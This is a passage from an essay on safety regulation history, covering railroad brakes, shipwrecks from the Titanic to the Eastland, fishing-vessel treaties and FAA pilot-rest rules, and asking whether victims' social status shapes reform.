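| 1897 | 161,397 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1899 | 178,851 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
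| 1901 | 209,043 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Deaths per thousand fell by 59% from 1893 to 1908, but more than half of that drop came in the first year, when railroads had little time to refit their cars. A depression better explains that early drop. Railroads employed 11% fewer trainmen in 1894 than in 1893, and Aldrich notes that industrial accidents tended to rise in booms, when firms worked at full capacity and hired many new people.

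The injury figures are better evidence that the law worked. The injury rate fell by 60% between 1899 and 1901, as the final deadline passed, while the number of trainmen grew by 17%. It then stayed at about 11 to 14 per thousand. The true improvement may be larger than the table shows, because railroads had become better at reporting accidents, according to the Railway Age Gazette, a trade journal.

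Freight-car brakes spread faster after the Act too. Hutchinson gives the share of freight cars with air brakes as about 19% in 1893 and 73% in 1901. The share rose by about three percentage points a year in the four years before the Act and by nearly seven a year in the eight years after it. New technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so some of this acceleration might have happened without the Act. Railroads also did not always use the brakes they had, and in 1907 the ICC found that several large railroads still stopped some trains by hand.

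Trainmen's overall risk fell much less. Aldrich's death rate for American trainmen from all causes was 8.52 per thousand in 1889, 6.45 in 1895 and 7.35 in 1901. The death rate from coupling and braking fell between 1895 and 1901, so the rate from all other causes must have risen, from about 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand. The depression had ended and traffic had recovered, and longer freight trains with better brakes may have brought new dangers. In Britain the rate from all causes fell from 4.26 to 2.21 between 1889 and 1901. By 1901 American trainmen were almost as safe as British trainmen when coupling cars (0.78 deaths per thousand against 0.74), but they were more than three times as likely to die at work.

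### Freight cars that changed hands

Usselman's explanation for the slow spread of freight brakes depends less on who the victims were. Freight cars travelled all over the country, so a company that put air brakes on its own cars would often see them leave in another company's train and would receive unequipped cars in return. Passenger trains had less of this problem.

A railroad could gain little by acting alone. The air has to pass through every car between the locomotive and the last working brake, so one car without a pipe cuts off all the cars behind it. If a share p of cars have air brakes and the cars are in random order, a long train has on average p/(1 − p) braked cars before the first car without them. At 8% that is less than a tenth of a car, at 50% it is one car, and at 90% it is nine. Yard crews could sort the braked cars to the front, but that meant more coupling. Automatic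 couplers had a similar problem, since both cars needed one. If half of all cars had them, only a quarter of the joins between cars would be automatic.

The brake also worked badly on long trains. When the engineer let air out at the front, the pressure took time to drop at the back, so the rear cars ran into the front ones. The Master Car Builders' Association, a body of railroad engineers, ran trials in 1886 and 1887 that exposed the fault. By late 1887 Westinghouse had fixed it with a wider pipe and a new valve.

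Some western railroads, including the Union Pacific and the Northern Pacific, adopted freight brakes early. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for western companies to act together, which supports the coordination argument. These railroads also crossed mountains, where a train without good brakes could run away.

Technical faults and the exchange of cars can explain most of the delay before about 1888, but less of the delay after that. Savage reports that the industry's own car-exchange agreements required the automatic coupler from 1887 and the Westinghouse brake from 1888. Yet according to Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction*, fewer than 8% of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers in 1889. Four years later, four-fifths of freight cars still had no air brakes.

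The railroads' response to the proposed law is also evidence that coordination was not the only obstacle. A rule that bound every company at once would have solved a pure coordination problem, and the Act also let a railroad that had equipped its cars refuse unequipped ones from other lines. Railroads that were only waiting for each other to act should have welcomed it. Some did want a single federal standard in place of conflicting state laws, but McDonald reports that railroads generally opposed safety regulation because of its cost and its effect on operations. The economic historian Albert Fishlow later argued that they had been right to wait, because air brakes raised productivity less than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that managers did not understand the economics well enough to make that calculation.

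Handholds provide a better test than brakes of whether railroads had enough reason to protect trainmen. A handhold, which gives a brakeman something to grip between moving cars, needs no new technology and works whatever equipment the next car has. Other railroads' crews would have received some of the benefit, but a company's own crews would have gained whenever its cars were on its own lines. Few cars had handholds before Congress required them, which suggests that railroads had too little reason to protect trainmen even when they could do it cheaply and alone.

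### Trespassers

Railroads killed more trespassers than employees or passengers. Savage's rate for 1890, 47 deaths per million Americans, amounts to about 3,000 deaths in a population of 63 million. The dead included people who walked along the tracks and probably some suicides.

The safety laws that Savage lists from 1893 to 1910 covered equipment, explosives, working hours, accident reports, and compensation for employees and shippers, but none was aimed at trespassers. Between 1890 and 1910, passenger deaths per mile travelled fell by 58%, while trespasser deaths per train-mile fell by only 6%.

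Trespassers paid no fares, drew no wages and had no union, so this neglect fits the argument about victims. But protecting them would also have been expensive, since the country had about 167,000 miles of railroad in 1890. Many trespassers also knew they were taking a risk, and Savage thinks the public was complacent about the danger. The death rate per train mile fell by almost three-quarters between 1910 and 1920, although none of the federal laws Savage lists had required railroads to keep people off the tracks.

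## The Titanic and the shipwrecks that changed less

Between 1904 and 1915, several passenger ships sank with similar death tolls but very different people on board. Comparing them helps show whether the victims' social rank affected the reforms that followed. The *Titanic* sank in 1912, killing 817 passengers, some of them millionaires. The *Eastland*, a Chicago excursion steamer, capsized in 1915 and killed 841, nearly all factory workers and their families. If safety improves mainly when powerful people die, the *Titanic* should have led to much stronger laws than the *Eastland*.

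A handful of wrecks is not enough to establish whether the victims' identity affects safety reform. The ships differed in size, flag and route as well as in who was aboard, and a law that follows a wreck may have already been planned. Historians also write more about wrecks that led to reform than about those that didn't. A few cases can still refute a strong version of the claim, such as that lawmakers never act when only poor people drown.

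### Who died on the Titanic

The *Titanic*, a British liner on its first voyage to New York, struck an iceberg on the night of 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Numbers Saved*, counted the survivors by group:

| Group | On board | Saved | Died | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 325 | 203 | 122 | 62% |
| Second class | 285 | 118 | 167 | 41% |
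| Third class | 706 | 178 | 528 | 25% |
| Crew | 885 | 212 | 673 | 24% |

Third-class passengers and crew made up 81% of the dead, and first-class passengers 8%. Women and children went to the boats first, and third class had a larger share of men, but this explains little of the gap in survival between the two classes. If third-class men, women and children had survived at the same rates as their counterparts in first class, about 55% of third class would have lived, rather than 25%.

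In *Third Class Passengers*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, Lord Mersey, the judge in charge, rejected suggestions that the crew had kept third-class passengers away from the boats. He blamed the passengers' reluctance to leave the ship and their baggage, and the position of their quarters at the ship's two ends. Even the lawyer for some of the bereaved third-class families said there was no evidence of discrimination. But the shipping line had decided where to put the third-class cabins, so poorer passengers could face a longer and more confusing route to the boats even if no officer turned them back.

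### A lifeboat rule that stopped at 10,000 tons

The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for about half the people on board, and this was legal. *Board of Trade's Administration*, from the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, explains the rule. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, based the minimum on a ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume, rather than on the number of people it carried. The scale ended at "10,000 and upwards" because the largest emigrant steamer then measured 12,952 tons. Any ship of 10,000 tons or more needed 16 boats with a total capacity of 5,500 cubic feet. An emigrant ship without enough room for everyone had to add three-quarters more capacity, in boats or rafts. At ten cubic feet per person, the total came to 962 places.

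The *Titanic* measured 46,328 tons and could lawfully carry 3,547 people. Its owners provided 1,178 lifeboat places, which was more than regulations required but about a third of what a full ship would need.

The stricter rule for emigrant ships fits poorly with the elite-victim hypothesis. In 1886 a committee of Board of Trade officials called emigrant steamers the most important class of ship to protect. It found that a steamer carrying 1,200 people was required to have boats for only 216, and it recommended doubling the boats and persuading owners to carry rafts for everyone else. Officials were recommending better protection for poor passengers 26 years before the *Titanic* sank.

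The rule then stayed the same while ships more than tripled in size. Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, gave the inquiry several reasons for not changing it. He said that Atlantic passenger travel had an excellent record, newer ships were stronger, and fixed routes and wireless had reduced the danger. He argued that more than 16 boats would crowd the decks, that the extra sailors needed to man them would have nothing to do during the crossing, and that many owners exceeded the minimum by choice. None of these reasons concerned the passengers' rank. Mersey thought there was "much force" in them but found that they did not excuse the delay.

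The Board had begun to revise its lifeboat rule before the disaster. Members of Parliament asked about the boats on the *Titanic*'s sister ship in November 1910, and by March 1911 four officials had drafted scales that required more lifeboat space. The most demanding would have given the *Titanic* places for everyone on board the night it sank, though the official who drafted it also proposed a lower requirement for ships with good watertight compartments, which would have cut the number to 1,750. An advisory committee reported in July 1911, but the old rule was still in force when the ship sank nine months later. The disaster may therefore have done more to speed up reform than to cause it.

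The *Titanic* fits poorly with the exposure version of the claim, that decision-makers invest more in safety when they share the danger. Wealthy people had crossed the Atlantic for years in ships with too few lifeboats. J. Bruce Ismay, the chairman of the line that owned the *Titanic*, was on board and escaped in a lifeboat. Thomas Andrews, who had led the ship's design, was also on board and died. Decision-makers who share a danger will spend money to reduce it only if they believe it exists, and The Spectator (1914) recalled that before the wreck the public had thought great liners were unsinkable and carried boats for all.

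### The treaty that followed

A United States Senate subcommittee with the power to summon witnesses opened hearings in New York within days of the sinking, as Khan notes in *The International Ice Patrol*. The British inquiry opened on 2 May, and on 30 July Mersey (1912), in *Report of a Formal Investigation*, blamed the collision on excessive speed.

In April 1912, the month of the sinking, American officials issued a circular that based lifeboat places on passenger numbers instead of tonnage (Christensen 2015, *Remembering the Eastland*). In July, Congress required passenger ships to keep a constant radio watch. This change also began before the wreck, since diplomats had already planned an international radio conference for that summer.

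Delegates from 13 countries then met in London from November 1913 to January 1914 and agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, known as SOLAS. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, it included these measures:

- Every ship it covered needed lifeboats and lifejackets for everybody on board, including the crew. The Spectator's summary is more exact: boats for at least three-quarters, and boats or rafts for the rest.
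- Larger passenger ships had to keep a continuous radio watch.
- An international patrol would warn ships of icebergs and destroy drifting wrecks.
- Inspectors would examine ships during construction and certify them each year.
- Every member of the crew would have an emergency duty, with regular drills.

Requiring a lifeboat place for everyone on board protects people of all ranks, as air brakes do on a passenger train. Third-class passengers and crew gained most from this rule because they had been the least likely to survive.

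The Spectator expected the treaty to take effect in July 1915, but by then Europe was at war. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ever ratified it, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing some of its terms until the war ended. In 1929 The Spectator's *Safety at Sea* complained that none of the ratifying states had enforced all the regulations. The treaty still shaped national rules in Britain, France, the United States and Scandinavia, according to Ships & Ports' *The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea*. Eighteen countries negotiated a replacement in 1929, which came into force in 1933, 21 years after the *Titanic* sank.

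The treaties protected some people less than others. The 1914 rules required wireless on cargo ships only if they had more than fifty people aboard, which left out crews of ordinary size. Many safety measures reached cargo ships only with the 1960 version, according to the *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency. The 1929 treaty also allowed looser rules for "special trades", chiefly ships that carried large numbers of pilgrims without berths. Owners of those ships had to provide life-saving equipment only as far as the trade permitted, according to a summary held by the archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes. These rules are better evidence for the argument about victims than the *Titanic* is, because they set different standards of protection for different groups facing the same dangers at sea.

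### The General Slocum and the Eastland

Congress also acted after wrecks that killed hardly anyone of influence. On 15 June 1904 the *General Slocum*, a wooden paddle steamer, caught fire in New York's East River. Smithsonian magazine's *A Spectacle of Horror* describes how a Lutheran church had chartered it for an outing, and most of the party were women and children from Manhattan's Little Germany. The United States Commission of Investigation (1904) counted 955 dead among 1,358 passengers and two among the crew of 30. Other counts run as high as 1,031.

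The commission traced much of the toll to cheap or rotten equipment. The fire hose was plain linen that cost less than 20 cents a foot, and nobody had ever run water through it. It failed, and the commission saw a "strong probability" that the crew could have controlled the fire with a hose of legal strength. The covers of many life-preservers had rotted, and the cork ran out when passengers pulled at them. The crew had held no drills that year. Two government inspectors had examined the ship less than six weeks before the fire. Investigators also found that a New Jersey firm had been hiding iron bars inside the cork blocks it sold for life-preservers, to increase their weight.

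In October President Theodore Roosevelt ordered the removal of three inspection officials, and the U.S. Congress's *An Act To amend sections forty-four hundred and seventeen* (1905) became law on 3 March 1905, less than nine months after the fire. It required a life-preserver for every person on board and the destruction of defective ones in front of an inspector. Inspectors could take away the certificate of a ship that failed to comply. A company executive who knowingly allowed a fatal violation could go to prison for up to ten years, so the people who made the spending decisions bore some of the risk.

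A strict elite-victim account cannot explain this law. However, the department in charge had sent Congress a revision of the steamboat laws in March 1904, which failed, so officials already had proposals ready when the fire happened. Most of the victims were children, and they died within sight of the country's largest city, so public shock may have led to the law even though the victims lacked the influence to bring it about.

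The *Eastland* disaster is a closer match for the *Titanic*. On 24 July 1915, some 2,500 people boarded the ship at its dock on the Chicago River for the Western Electric company's annual picnic. It leaned to one side, righted itself twice, then rolled over. Seventy percent of those who died were under 25. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania* describes the close-knit Polish, Czech and Hungarian neighbourhoods around the factory, where mourners hung black crepe on house after house.

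Reforms prompted by the *Titanic* probably contributed to the *Eastland*'s capsizing. The ship originally carried six lifeboats. By July 1915 it had 11 boats and 37 rafts, all on its top deck, because the owners wanted a larger passenger allowance before a new lifeboat law took effect that November. A shipping executive had told the Senate in 1913 that such a law would make a Great Lakes steamer capsize. Nobody tested how the extra weight affected the ship's stability. Its metacentric height, a measure of how strongly a ship returns to upright, had fallen to four inches, compared with a normal two to four feet.

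How much the added lifeboats contributed to the wreck is disputed. The last batch of boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons, and the owners had also laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete on the lower decks that spring, though weight does more harm the higher it sits. The ship had nearly capsized in 1904, long before it carried the extra boats. Marine Review (1915), a shipping trade journal, carried a dispatch insisting that the seamen's law had "absolutely no bearing" on the case, even though shipowners disliked the law and had more reason than its supporters to blame it for the wreck.

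The families received almost nothing. Maritime law capped the owners' liability at the value of the wreck, $46,000, or about $55 for each person killed. A railroad of the period might have paid $200 for a dead brakeman. The salvage firm and the coal supplier also had first claim on the $46,000. In the earlier model's terms, the share of harm returned to the firm was close to zero, and it would have been just as low if the victims had all been bankers, because the cap depended on the value of the ship.

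The city of Chicago ordered stability tests for large lake steamers within two weeks. Workers on one ship moved 7,500 hundred-pound sandbags to one side and measured the tilt. Federal reform took longer. An act of February 1917 gave senior inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers, but a proposal for a board of naval architects to approve ship designs had difficulty getting through Congress. By 1925 the rules required a stability test before some passenger vessels could receive their first certificate, according to Marine Review (1925).

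| Wreck | Dead | Most of the dead | First change in rules | First new American statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *General Slocum*, 1904 | 957 | Women and children from an immigrant parish | The statute itself | Under 9 months |
| *Titanic*, 1912 | 1,490 | Third-class passengers and crew | American lifeboat rule, same month | About 3 months (radio) |
| *Eastland*, 1915 | 844 | Factory workers and their families | Chicago's stability tests, within two weeks | Under 19 months |

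The *Titanic* drew the fastest response in this table, but that depends on which step counts as the response. Congress took almost three years to pass a lifeboat law, far longer than it took to act on life-preservers after the *General Slocum*. The *Titanic* also sailed between countries, so rules for such ships needed a treaty, while Congress could regulate excursion steamers on its own. The *Titanic*'s death toll was about 50 percent higher than that of either American steamer.

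Ted Wachholz, the president of a society that commemorates the *Eastland*, thinks people forgot the ship because "there wasn't anyone rich or famous onboard". He may be right about public memory, but it is less clear that the victims' status also affected the law.

### Plimsoll and the coffin ships

Merchant seamen waited far longer for protection than excursion passengers did. *Plimsoll at 200* (Jones, 2024) reports that in Britain around 1870, about 500 seamen a year drowned because ships were overloaded or unseaworthy. Critics called the worst vessels coffin ships. An owner could insure a ship for more than it was worth and profit if it sank, which amounts to a negative r in the model. *Plimsoll draws the line* (Boult, 2026) explains that an 1870 law allowed courts to jail seamen who signed on, often without seeing the ship, and then refused to board. This law undermined the wage channel,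 which depends on workers being free to leave.

Samuel Plimsoll, a coal merchant and member of Parliament, took up their cause. He wanted every ship to have a load line, a mark on the hull that must stay above the water, so that inspectors could see whether the ship was overloaded. His book *Our Seamen* brought the issue to national attention in January 1873, and by March the government had announced a royal commission. The commission did not recommend a fixed line, and Plimsoll's bill failed by three votes in 1874. When the government dropped its shipping bill in July 1875, Plimsoll shook his fist in the face of the prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli. The public took Plimsoll's side, and within weeks Parliament passed a temporary act, which it made permanent in 1876.

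The new law let owners choose where to put the line, and one master painted it on the funnel. Parliament fixed the line's position only in 1890, 17 years after *Our Seamen*, so the law constrained owners little for its first 14 years. Plimsoll's campaign still shows that victims without money or influence can win a law if someone rouses the public for them, as James Q. Wilson's theory of regulation would predict.

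Glover (2020), in *Samuel Plimsoll and the 1880 Carriage of Grain Legislation*, argues that Plimsoll was careless with facts and that experts did most of the work. Plimsoll told the royal commission that officials had held only three inquiries into lost ships in 1869, when they had held 37. By Plimsoll's own figures, 200 fewer people died in 1871 than in 1861. Glover is related to John Glover, a shipowner who published a rebuttal of *Our Seamen*, but the inaccuracies appear in the commission's report. Experts also disagreed about where the load line should go on different types of ship, and a committee did not produce usable tables until 1885. The delay was therefore partly technical, but it also happened because the ministry's officials and many owners opposed regulation on principle.

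Parliament had tried to protect crews much earlier. In 1839 it restricted cargo on open decks, which lawmakers blamed for losses of ships and seamen, and in 1862 it repealed the restriction. *Safety regulation at sea*, an economic study, found that the restriction had a perverse effect, perhaps because owners replaced deck cargo with riskier ways of earning money or took less care in other ways.

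### Ferries and bulk carriers under one treaty

Wrecks since 1980 allow a comparison between passengers and crews under the same rules. The 1974 version of SOLAS came into force that year with a procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object (IMO, *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*). Governments no longer had to wait, as they had after 1914, for ratifications that might never come.

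On 6 March 1987 the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. Many passengers were on cheap day trips that a tabloid newspaper had promoted. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, but the company's managers had refused. In April 1988 governments amended SOLAS to require such indicators. After the Baltic ferry *Estonia* sank in September 1994, killing 852 people, governments adopted stricter rules for ferries of its type in November 1995. Neither ship was known for elite passengers, yet both sinkings led to quick reform.

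Crews of bulk carriers, the large ships that carry ore, coal and grain, waited longer for new safety rules. The British carrier *Derbyshire* vanished in a typhoon off Japan in September 1980 with all 44 people on board. Hundreds more seafarers died as other bulk carriers sank in the 1980s and 1990s. The British government at first declined to hold a formal inquiry into the *Derbyshire*, and the families campaigned for years. In 1994 an expedition paid for by an international federation of transport unions found the wreck. Governments added a chapter on bulk carriers to SOLAS in 1997, 17 years after the *Derbyshire* sank, and it took effect in 1999. After each of the two ferry disasters, governments had changed the rules in about 14 months.

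The same treaty and procedure applied to all these ships, so the legal rules cannot explain the difference. The visibility of the cause can explain some of it. Everyone could see how the *Herald* had flooded, while the *Derbyshire* lay about four kilometres down and had no survivors. Bulk carriers also sank one at a time, with crews of a few dozen. But investigators might have got evidence from the *Derbyshire* much sooner if someone had paid to look for the wreck, as a union body eventually did.

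The treaty did not cover the *Doña Paz*, a Philippine ferry that collided with an oil tanker on 20 December 1987. Both ships burned. Estimates put the dead at more than 4,000, which would make it the deadliest peacetime disaster at sea. The exact number is unknown because the ferry carried far more people than the roughly 1,500 on its passenger list. Most of the passengers were ordinary Filipinos travelling to Manila before Christmas.

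SOLAS covers international voyages, but the *Doña Paz* was sailing between Philippine islands. So the sinking of the *Herald*, which killed about a twentieth as many people in the same year, led to changes in world rules, while protection for Philippine ferry passengers depended on the Philippine government. In 2008 another ferry belonging to the *Doña Paz*'s company sank in a typhoon, killing about 800 people. SOLAS doesn't cover rich passengers on domestic voyages either, but wealthy countries can more easily enforce strict rules of their own, and wealthy Filipinos could fly. Jones, citing experts at Lloyd's Register, a ship-classification body, reports that overloaded domestic ferries remain the most worrying breaches of load rules. Such disasters also happen in wealthier countries. In 2014 the overloaded South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank, killing 304 people, most of them schoolchildren.

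### Fishers

Fishing crews have waited longest for a safety treaty. Governments agreed on one for fishing vessels at Torremolinos in Spain in 1977 and revised it in 1993, but neither version came into force. The agreement they reached in Cape Town in 2012 needed the consent of at least 22 states with 3,600 large fishing vessels between them. It met that condition on 24 February 2026, according to IMO's *Argentina accedes to the Cape Town Agreement* (2026). DNV's *Global regulatory framework for fishing vessels safety* gives the date of entry into force as 24 February 2027, about 50 years after the Torremolinos treaty.

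Treaty procedure explains part of the delay, since an amendment to SOLAS passes unless governments object, while a new fishing treaty takes effect only after enough of them join. But governments could have chosen easier terms or given fishing safety higher priority, and they had less reason to than they did for passenger ships. Governments want foreign ferries to be safe when their own citizens ride on them. An unsafe fishing boat carries few passengers or customers and mostly kills its own crew, whom Perrow classes as first-party victims.

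The new agreement sets standards for stability, machinery, fire protection and life-saving equipment on vessels at least 24 metres long. IMO puts the number of such vessels at more than 45,000, and the 28 states that had joined by February 2026 account for 3,754 of them, about 8%. China, which has the largest distant-water fishing fleet, had not joined. Member states can inspect foreign fishing vessels in their ports, which may extend the rules somewhat beyond their own fleets. Most of the world's fishers work on boats too small for the treaty to cover.

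Nobody knows how many people die fishing each year. The International Maritime Organization refers to thousands. The International Labour Organization long used a figure of 24,000, and in 2022 the FISH Safety Foundation, a charity, estimated more than 100,000. By comparison, the British inquiry into the *Titanic* could report that 72 of the ship's 325 stokers and other engine-room crew had survived.

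## What regulators spend to protect air passengers and others

American safety agencies publish estimates of what a major rule will cost and how many deaths it should prevent. In 1981 President Reagan ordered them to weigh costs against benefits, and every president since has kept some form of the requirement. The estimates can be used to compare how much spending the government requires to protect pilots, passengers, workers and neighbours. They cover only the rules that officials chose to analyse, so they leave out dangers that no agency took up.

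### Pricing a rule

Agencies assign each prevented death the value of a statistical life, which wage studies try to measure. The US Department of Transportation uses $13.7m in 2024 prices. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used $7.4m in 2006 prices, or about $12m after adjusting for inflation alone.

Suppose a rule on pilots' hours would cost airlines $500m over ten years and halve the chance of an otherwise certain crash. If the aircraft carries 100 people, the rule prevents 50 expected deaths, worth $685m, and passes a cost-benefit test. If it is a cargo aircraft with a crew of four, the rule prevents two expected deaths, worth $27m, and fails. The pilots are equally tired in both cases, and both calculations use $13.7m per life, so the results differ only because the cargo aircraft carries fewer people.

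The Department of Transportation assigns the same value to every life, whatever the person's age or income, so its method cannot openly favour the rich. Groups with influence can resist being assigned a lower value. In 2002 the EPA tried an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Organizations of older Americans protested, and the agency dropped the discount in 2003.

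### The pilot rest rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress ordered new limits on pilots' hours in August 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued them in December 2011. The agency's account, *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012), notes that investigators had not named fatigue as a cause of the crash. They had been making recommendations about fatigue since 1972, including some after three cargo crew members died at Kansas City following a shortened rest break.

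The old rules effectively let pilots work 16 hours a day, day or night. The new ones set shorter limits for night work and required ten hours off before a duty period, with the chance to sleep for eight. The FAA cited a study in which the share of pilots with 13 or more hours on duty was over five and a half times as high among accident pilots as among pilots in general.

The FAA's first proposal, in September 2010, also covered cargo airlines, because the agency considered the causes of fatigue universal. The final rule left them out. Complying would have cost them $306m over ten years, while preventing one fatal cargo crash was worth between $20.35m and $32.55m, depending on the number of crew. The rule would have had to prevent between nine and fifteen such crashes for its benefits to match that cost. The $12.2m difference between the low and high values of a prevented crash fits crews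 of two and four, with each life worth about $6.1m. That is close to the $6.2m the department then used for everyone, so the FAA does not seem to have valued pilots' lives less than other people's.

The passenger rule did not clearly pass the same test. It cost $390m, against benefits of $376m in the main estimate and $716m in the high one. The FAA argued that benefits it had not quantified would make up the difference. Discounted at 7% a year, the main estimate was $247m of benefits for $297m of costs. The FAA accepted the passenger rule despite this shortfall, but the gap between costs and benefits was much wider for cargo.

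The FAA also refused charter airlines' request to keep their longer hours for passenger flights. It called duty periods of 16 hours, or 30 with relief pilots, "almost always unsafe for passenger operations". Cargo airlines could keep using the old limits.

Pilots' unions objected to the FAA considering cost at all. Congress had told the agency to rely on the best scientific information and had listed twelve matters to consider, none of them cost. The head of the UPS pilots' union, quoted in Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Rejects Call to Expand Rest Rule to Cargo Operators* (2012), did not believe Congress meant to address fatigue "only if the price-is-right". AVweb reported that the union's lawyers argued the FAA had not distinguished between cargo and passenger crews for more than seven decades. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, had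 also supported a single standard because it saw no scientific reason to allow some pilots longer hours.

While the case was pending, the FAA found errors in its cargo estimates and redid them. In 2014 it estimated that covering cargo airlines would cost $452m and bring benefits of $3m to $10m. The lower benefit figure is less than the agency had earlier counted for one crew member. In *Independent Pilots Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the agency, holding that agencies may consider cost unless Congress has clearly forbidden it.

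In August 2013, between the two analyses, a UPS cargo jet hit a hillside short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The cockpit recorder had captured them discussing the rule. The captain said there should be one level of safety for everybody, and the first officer agreed. Investigators listed the first officer's fatigue among the contributing factors, but attributed it partly to poor use of time off, which a duty limit cannot correct.

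Lobbying is another possible explanation for the exclusion. The Cargo Airline Association (2011) told White House reviewers that the proposed rules would "degrade, not enhance, safety" and offered its own version. Pilots' unions told AIN, in *Pilots Say Cargo Lobby Influenced FAA Fatigue Rule* (2012), that the industry had out-lobbied them. But the cost figures are enough to explain the result, since even a tenfold error in the benefits would not have reversed it. The episode also counts against a simple form of the power version of the claim, because pilots at UPS and FedEx are well paid and unionized, and their unions still lost.

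The cargo calculation gave little weight to people on the ground, and its range of benefits varied only with the number of crew. In November 2025 a UPS cargo jet lost an engine and crashed on take-off at Louisville, Kentucky, killing its crew of three and at least eleven people on the ground. Pilot fatigue did not cause that crash, but the deaths show that a cargo aircraft can kill more bystanders than crew.

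Cargo airlines are still exempt from the passenger rules unless they choose to adopt them, according to the federal code as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 121.480*. The Safe Skies Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would make the rules compulsory for them within 30 days, but Congress.wiki's *Safe Skies Act of 2026* records no progress since. Flight attendants, meanwhile, had successfully sued airlines under state laws on meal and rest breaks. In July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would override those laws, as Daleo (2026) explains in *FAA Aims to Block State, Local Crew Break Requirements*.

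### Air safety by country

Commercial flying has become much safer almost everywhere. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (MIT News) reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

| Countries | Risk of death per boarding, 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| United States, most of Europe, Australia, Canada, China, Israel, Japan, New Zealand | about 1 in 80 million |
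| Twenty others, including Brazil, India, the Philippines, South Africa and Turkey | about 1 in 80 million |
| All other countries | about 1 in 2 million |

The researchers grouped countries by their safety records, so chance could have produced much of the gap in the table. The two safest groups also had only seven fatal accidents between them in five years, and one crash in China accounted for 123 of their 153 deaths.

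In the Philippines, which is in the middle group, air passengers were about as safe as those in the United States, while ferries have had some of the deadliest accidents in the world. Filipinos who can afford to fly are richer on average than those who take an overnight ferry, so the contrast fits the claim that the identity of victims affects investment in safety. But it could also arise because airlines worldwide buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and follow international standards, while a domestic ferry owner can buy an old ship and overload it.

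Perrow thought influential passengers helped make airlines safe. If so, they would protect everyone else on board as well, because an airline can hardly sell a safer flight to the people in first class. As Savage explains in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, passengers share an aircraft, and the airline trains its pilots and maintains its fleet for the whole network. Passengers also cannot easily tell which airline is safer, so an airline that spent more on safety than its rivals could not charge extra for it, and mainstream airlines end up offering much the same safety. This argument holds even without powerful passengers, as long as crashes cost airlines a lot.

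### The 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX allow a rough comparison of victims. Boeing had given the plane software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 the software brought down a Lion Air flight within Indonesia, killing 189 people, nearly all Indonesian. On 10 March 2019 it brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Nairobi, killing 157 people from some 35 countries, including 18 Canadians, eight Americans and about 20 United Nations staff.

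After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis that December, it estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software. After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the aircraft within a day, Europe within two and the United States within three. The American grounding lasted 20 months.

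The difference could reflect who died. Some American politicians suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped, an argument that is easier to make about a foreign airline. But two crashes with the same pattern are also much stronger evidence of a design fault than one. American airlines were flying the MAX throughout those months, so the FAA left Americans, including members of Congress, exposed to the danger. That counts against the view that officials acted slowly because only distant strangers were at risk.

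Victims' families had more influence on what followed. They campaigned for a law that tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers, and Congress passed it in December 2020. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5bn to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA. Most of that, $1.77bn, compensated airlines that had bought the aircraft, while $500m went to the families, or about $1.4m for each person killed. Boeing also paid families who sued.

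### The airport that legislators use

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines jet arriving from Wichita collided with an Army helicopter near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. If decision-makers spend most on dangers they share, the airport should be among the best protected in the country, because it lies across the river from central Washington and many members of Congress fly home from it.

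Investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 pairs of aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other near Reagan National Airport. In May 2024 Congress added five daily round trips there, despite objections from senators from Virginia and Maryland, who said the airport was already too crowded. Legislators who used the airport themselves voted for the extra flights, perhaps because the new routes were convenient and the danger seemed remote.

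The helicopter had not been broadcasting its position. Aircraft near busy airports must normally do so through a system called ADS-B Out, but the military had used an exception. A companion system, ADS-B In, shows pilots the aircraft around them. No rule required it, although private pilots often get the same information from a portable receiver and an iPad. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy has said ADS-B In would have prevented the collision, according to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026).

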